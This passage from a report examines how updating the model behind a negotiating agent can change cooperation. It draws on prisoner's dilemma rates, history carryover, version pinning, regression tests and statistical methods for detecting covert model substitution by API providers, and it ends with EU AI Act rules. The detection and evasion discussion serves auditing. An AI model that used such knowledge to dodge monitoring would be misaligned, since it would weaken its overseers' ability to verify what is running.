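*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also gives reason not to expect a general decline. It tested four newer models in simulated populations playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

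Even an update that makes a partner more cooperative may not restore cooperation. Affonso also measured how models responded to the other player's last action:

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against a partner that follows these rates. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, constant defection earns 1.24 a round and constant cooperation earns 0.38, so the agent learns to defect. If Gemini 3 Flash then takes over, defection earns 1.01 and cooperation earns 2.51. But an agent that keeps defecting will see its partner cooperate even less than before, so it has to try cooperating to discover that cooperation now earns more.

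An update in the opposite direction is easier to notice. GPT-5 Mini cooperated only 10.5% of the time after the other player cooperated, so an agent that kept cooperating with it would soon see frequent defections. The agent would earn 0.32 a round, compared with 1.11 if it defected.

These calculations are rough because Affonso's rates are averages over several games and many kinds of partner. The models also began each game with an empty history, whereas a model that replaces another mid-relationship may inherit its predecessor's history.

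### When the new model inherits the old record

In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the model partway through series of shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks. They found that inheriting the old model's history can make the new model behave more like the old one. For example, a small model that normally used short search queries wrote more detailed ones after inheriting a larger model's history, and the larger model made fewer checks after inheriting the small one's.

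The carryover effect was weaker when the new model received a summary instead of the full record. The tasks involved only one agent, so they don't show whether willingness to cooperate carries over in the same way. If it does, an updated partner may at first continue its predecessor's habits, which could delay detection of the update.

Losing the interaction history can disrupt coordination even without a model change. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) kept the models in a negotiation the same but cleared one agent's context before every round. The share of rounds with the best joint result fell by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini, but rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a provider clears an agent's memory during an update, the lost history may therefore explain part of any change in cooperation.

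No published experiment appears to have measured cooperation between two deployed agents before and after a real update. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) comes close. It replaced one of two language-model agents with another under the same name, without telling either agent, but the replacements began with no memory and were not real updates. A direct test would save the histories of many pairs before an update, then continue each history once with the old version and once with the new one.

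### Safeguards for two negotiating agents

Suppose a manufacturer's agent and a supplier's agent negotiate delivery dates every week. The supplier's agent runs on a model rented from an AI provider. For a year, each agent has accepted an inconvenient date when the other needed it, and the other has later returned the favor. The provider then updates the model, and the supplier's agent stops returning favors.

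The supplier could have requested a dated version of the model. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) contrasts names such as "gpt-4o", which a provider can point to a newer model, with dated versions such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". Requesting a dated version prevents this kind of replacement until the provider retires that version. The provider can still change how it runs the model, and the supplier can still rewrite the agent's instructions. The supplier would have more control if it ran an open model on its own computers. Either way, the manufacturer depends on the supplier's choice.

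**Notice of change.** Facchini found that documents from six providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes. The providers could edit these documents, and they missed the promised period in both cases that Facchini could check. For comparison, New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. A provider's notice also goes to the supplier, so the manufacturer would hear about the change only if the supplier passed it on. The contract between them could require the supplier to do so.

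Announcing an update in advance can itself discourage cooperation. If the manufacturer's agent is told that next week's version of its partner will have no record of this week, it can refuse a favor now without risking retaliation, as in the last round of a repeated game. Letting the new version keep the history makes retaliation possible again.

A behavioral regression test gives the old and new versions the same situations and compares their responses. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends such tests across updates but does not measure how well they work. The supplier could save negotiations in which its agent owed a favor and count how often each version returned the favor. If the rate fell from 90% to 80%, the supplier would need about 200 negotiations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% false alarm rate.

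Individual answers can change without an update. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two fixed versions of Claude Sonnet, acting as judges, changed 5.16% and 3.57% of their verdicts across repeated runs. At the higher rate, about ten answers in 200 would change by chance. The supplier should therefore compare rates rather than individual answers, and do so separately for different situations, because an agent that returns fewer favors but grants more unprompted ones might have the same total as before.

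Statistical tests can show whether a service is still running the same model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly request a single token (a word or part of a word) and average the probabilities that the model assigns to possible tokens. Tracking these averages over time can reveal a change as small as one step of further training.

Some services do not disclose token probabilities. To detect updates to these services' models, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model can noticeably alter how often each token appears. If two tokens are exactly tied and an update raises one token's score by 0.05, that token's share rises from 50% to 62% at a temperature of 0.1, but only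 to 51% at a temperature of 1.

A provider might also substitute another model for only some requests, which *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) treats as a way to evade detection. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that a few hundred requests were enough to detect a substitute model answering 10% of them. It kept false alarms within its target on all 26 honest services tested. Both methods compare the service with a reference copy of the model, so the tester needs access to one.

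The supplier could use these tests, but the manufacturer would struggle to, because it can reach the model only through a negotiating agent with its own instructions and tools. An identity test also can't show whether a change affects cooperation. It might flag an update that leaves every negotiation unchanged, or miss new instructions never to return favors.

Whenever the supplier detects a change, it can revalidate its agent by testing it again before using it. In *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a register records each agent's model version and a fingerprint of its instructions. If an agent fails a test, the system blocks every agent that depends on it. In a simulation with 17 agents, one agent's failure blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. Nobody has yet shown that this works between firms, where neither has a complete register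 of the other's agents.

If a firm controls the weights of both versions, it can also train the replacement before introducing it. *TeamTR* (2026) describes using 500 situations from a team's earlier work to train a Qwen3 model to respond much as its Qwen2.5 predecessor did. This might preserve familiar conventions, but the method's theoretical guarantee does not cover the replacement step.

The table shows how the safeguards apply to four causes of a change in the supplier's agent.

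| Cause | Fixed version | Identity test on the model | Regression test on the whole agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider points the model's name to a newer model | Prevents it until retirement | Can detect it | Detects it if tested behavior changes |
| Provider changes how it runs a dated version | Does not prevent it | Detects it if outputs change enough | Detects it if tested behavior changes |
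| Supplier changes the agent's instructions or tools | Does not prevent it | Misses it | Detects it if tested behavior changes |
| The agent's history grows | Does not prevent it | Misses it | Detects it only if tests include long histories |

The supplier can apply most of these safeguards alone, but the manufacturer needs either the supplier's cooperation or evidence from their negotiations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe this as a general limit on agents that work across organizations. They list standards for identifying agents among the things still missing. A standard that only confirmed which company owned an agent would not reveal the change, because the owner stayed the same. Facchini proposes labeling every response with the version of the model that produced it. Negotiating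 agents would also need to report the versions of their instructions and tools.

Without such information, the manufacturer can monitor how often the supplier's agent returns favors and ask for smaller favors after an apparent change. This limits the manufacturer's losses while it finds out whether the new version will cooperate.

### Changes after deployment under EU law

The EU's AI Act regulates some changes to an AI system after it goes on the market. Under Article 3(23), a change is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen or planned in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the legal requirements) and it either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose.

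In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues applied this definition to agents. They argue that choosing from a documented set of tools or adapting within a conversation is not a substantial modification if the provider assessed that behavior beforehand. Continued training after deployment may be one if the provider did not assess it beforehand. The hardest case is behavior that emerges gradually, because there may be no single moment when the system changed.

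The European Commission's *Blue Guide*, a non-binding guide to product law, has a three-part test for software updates. An update makes a product legally new if:

1. it changes the product's original function, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not anticipate;
2. it changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk; and
3. someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

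Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. This rule can be hard to apply to agents because the Act treats a general-purpose model separately from an agent built on it, and different companies may be responsible for each.

The supplier's agent would probably not meet the test. Its performance has changed, but failing to return a favor over delivery dates creates no obvious safety hazard. The agent is also unlikely to count as high-risk, unlike one that screens job applicants. The manufacturer would therefore have to rely mainly on its contract with the supplier for notice or compensation.

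For high-risk agents, Nannini and colleagues recommend regularly saving snapshots of the tools, memory and rules an agent uses, and comparing its behavior with that of the version originally assessed. Without these records, they argue, a provider can't distinguish a real change from ordinary variation, and so can't show that the agent still meets the legal requirements.
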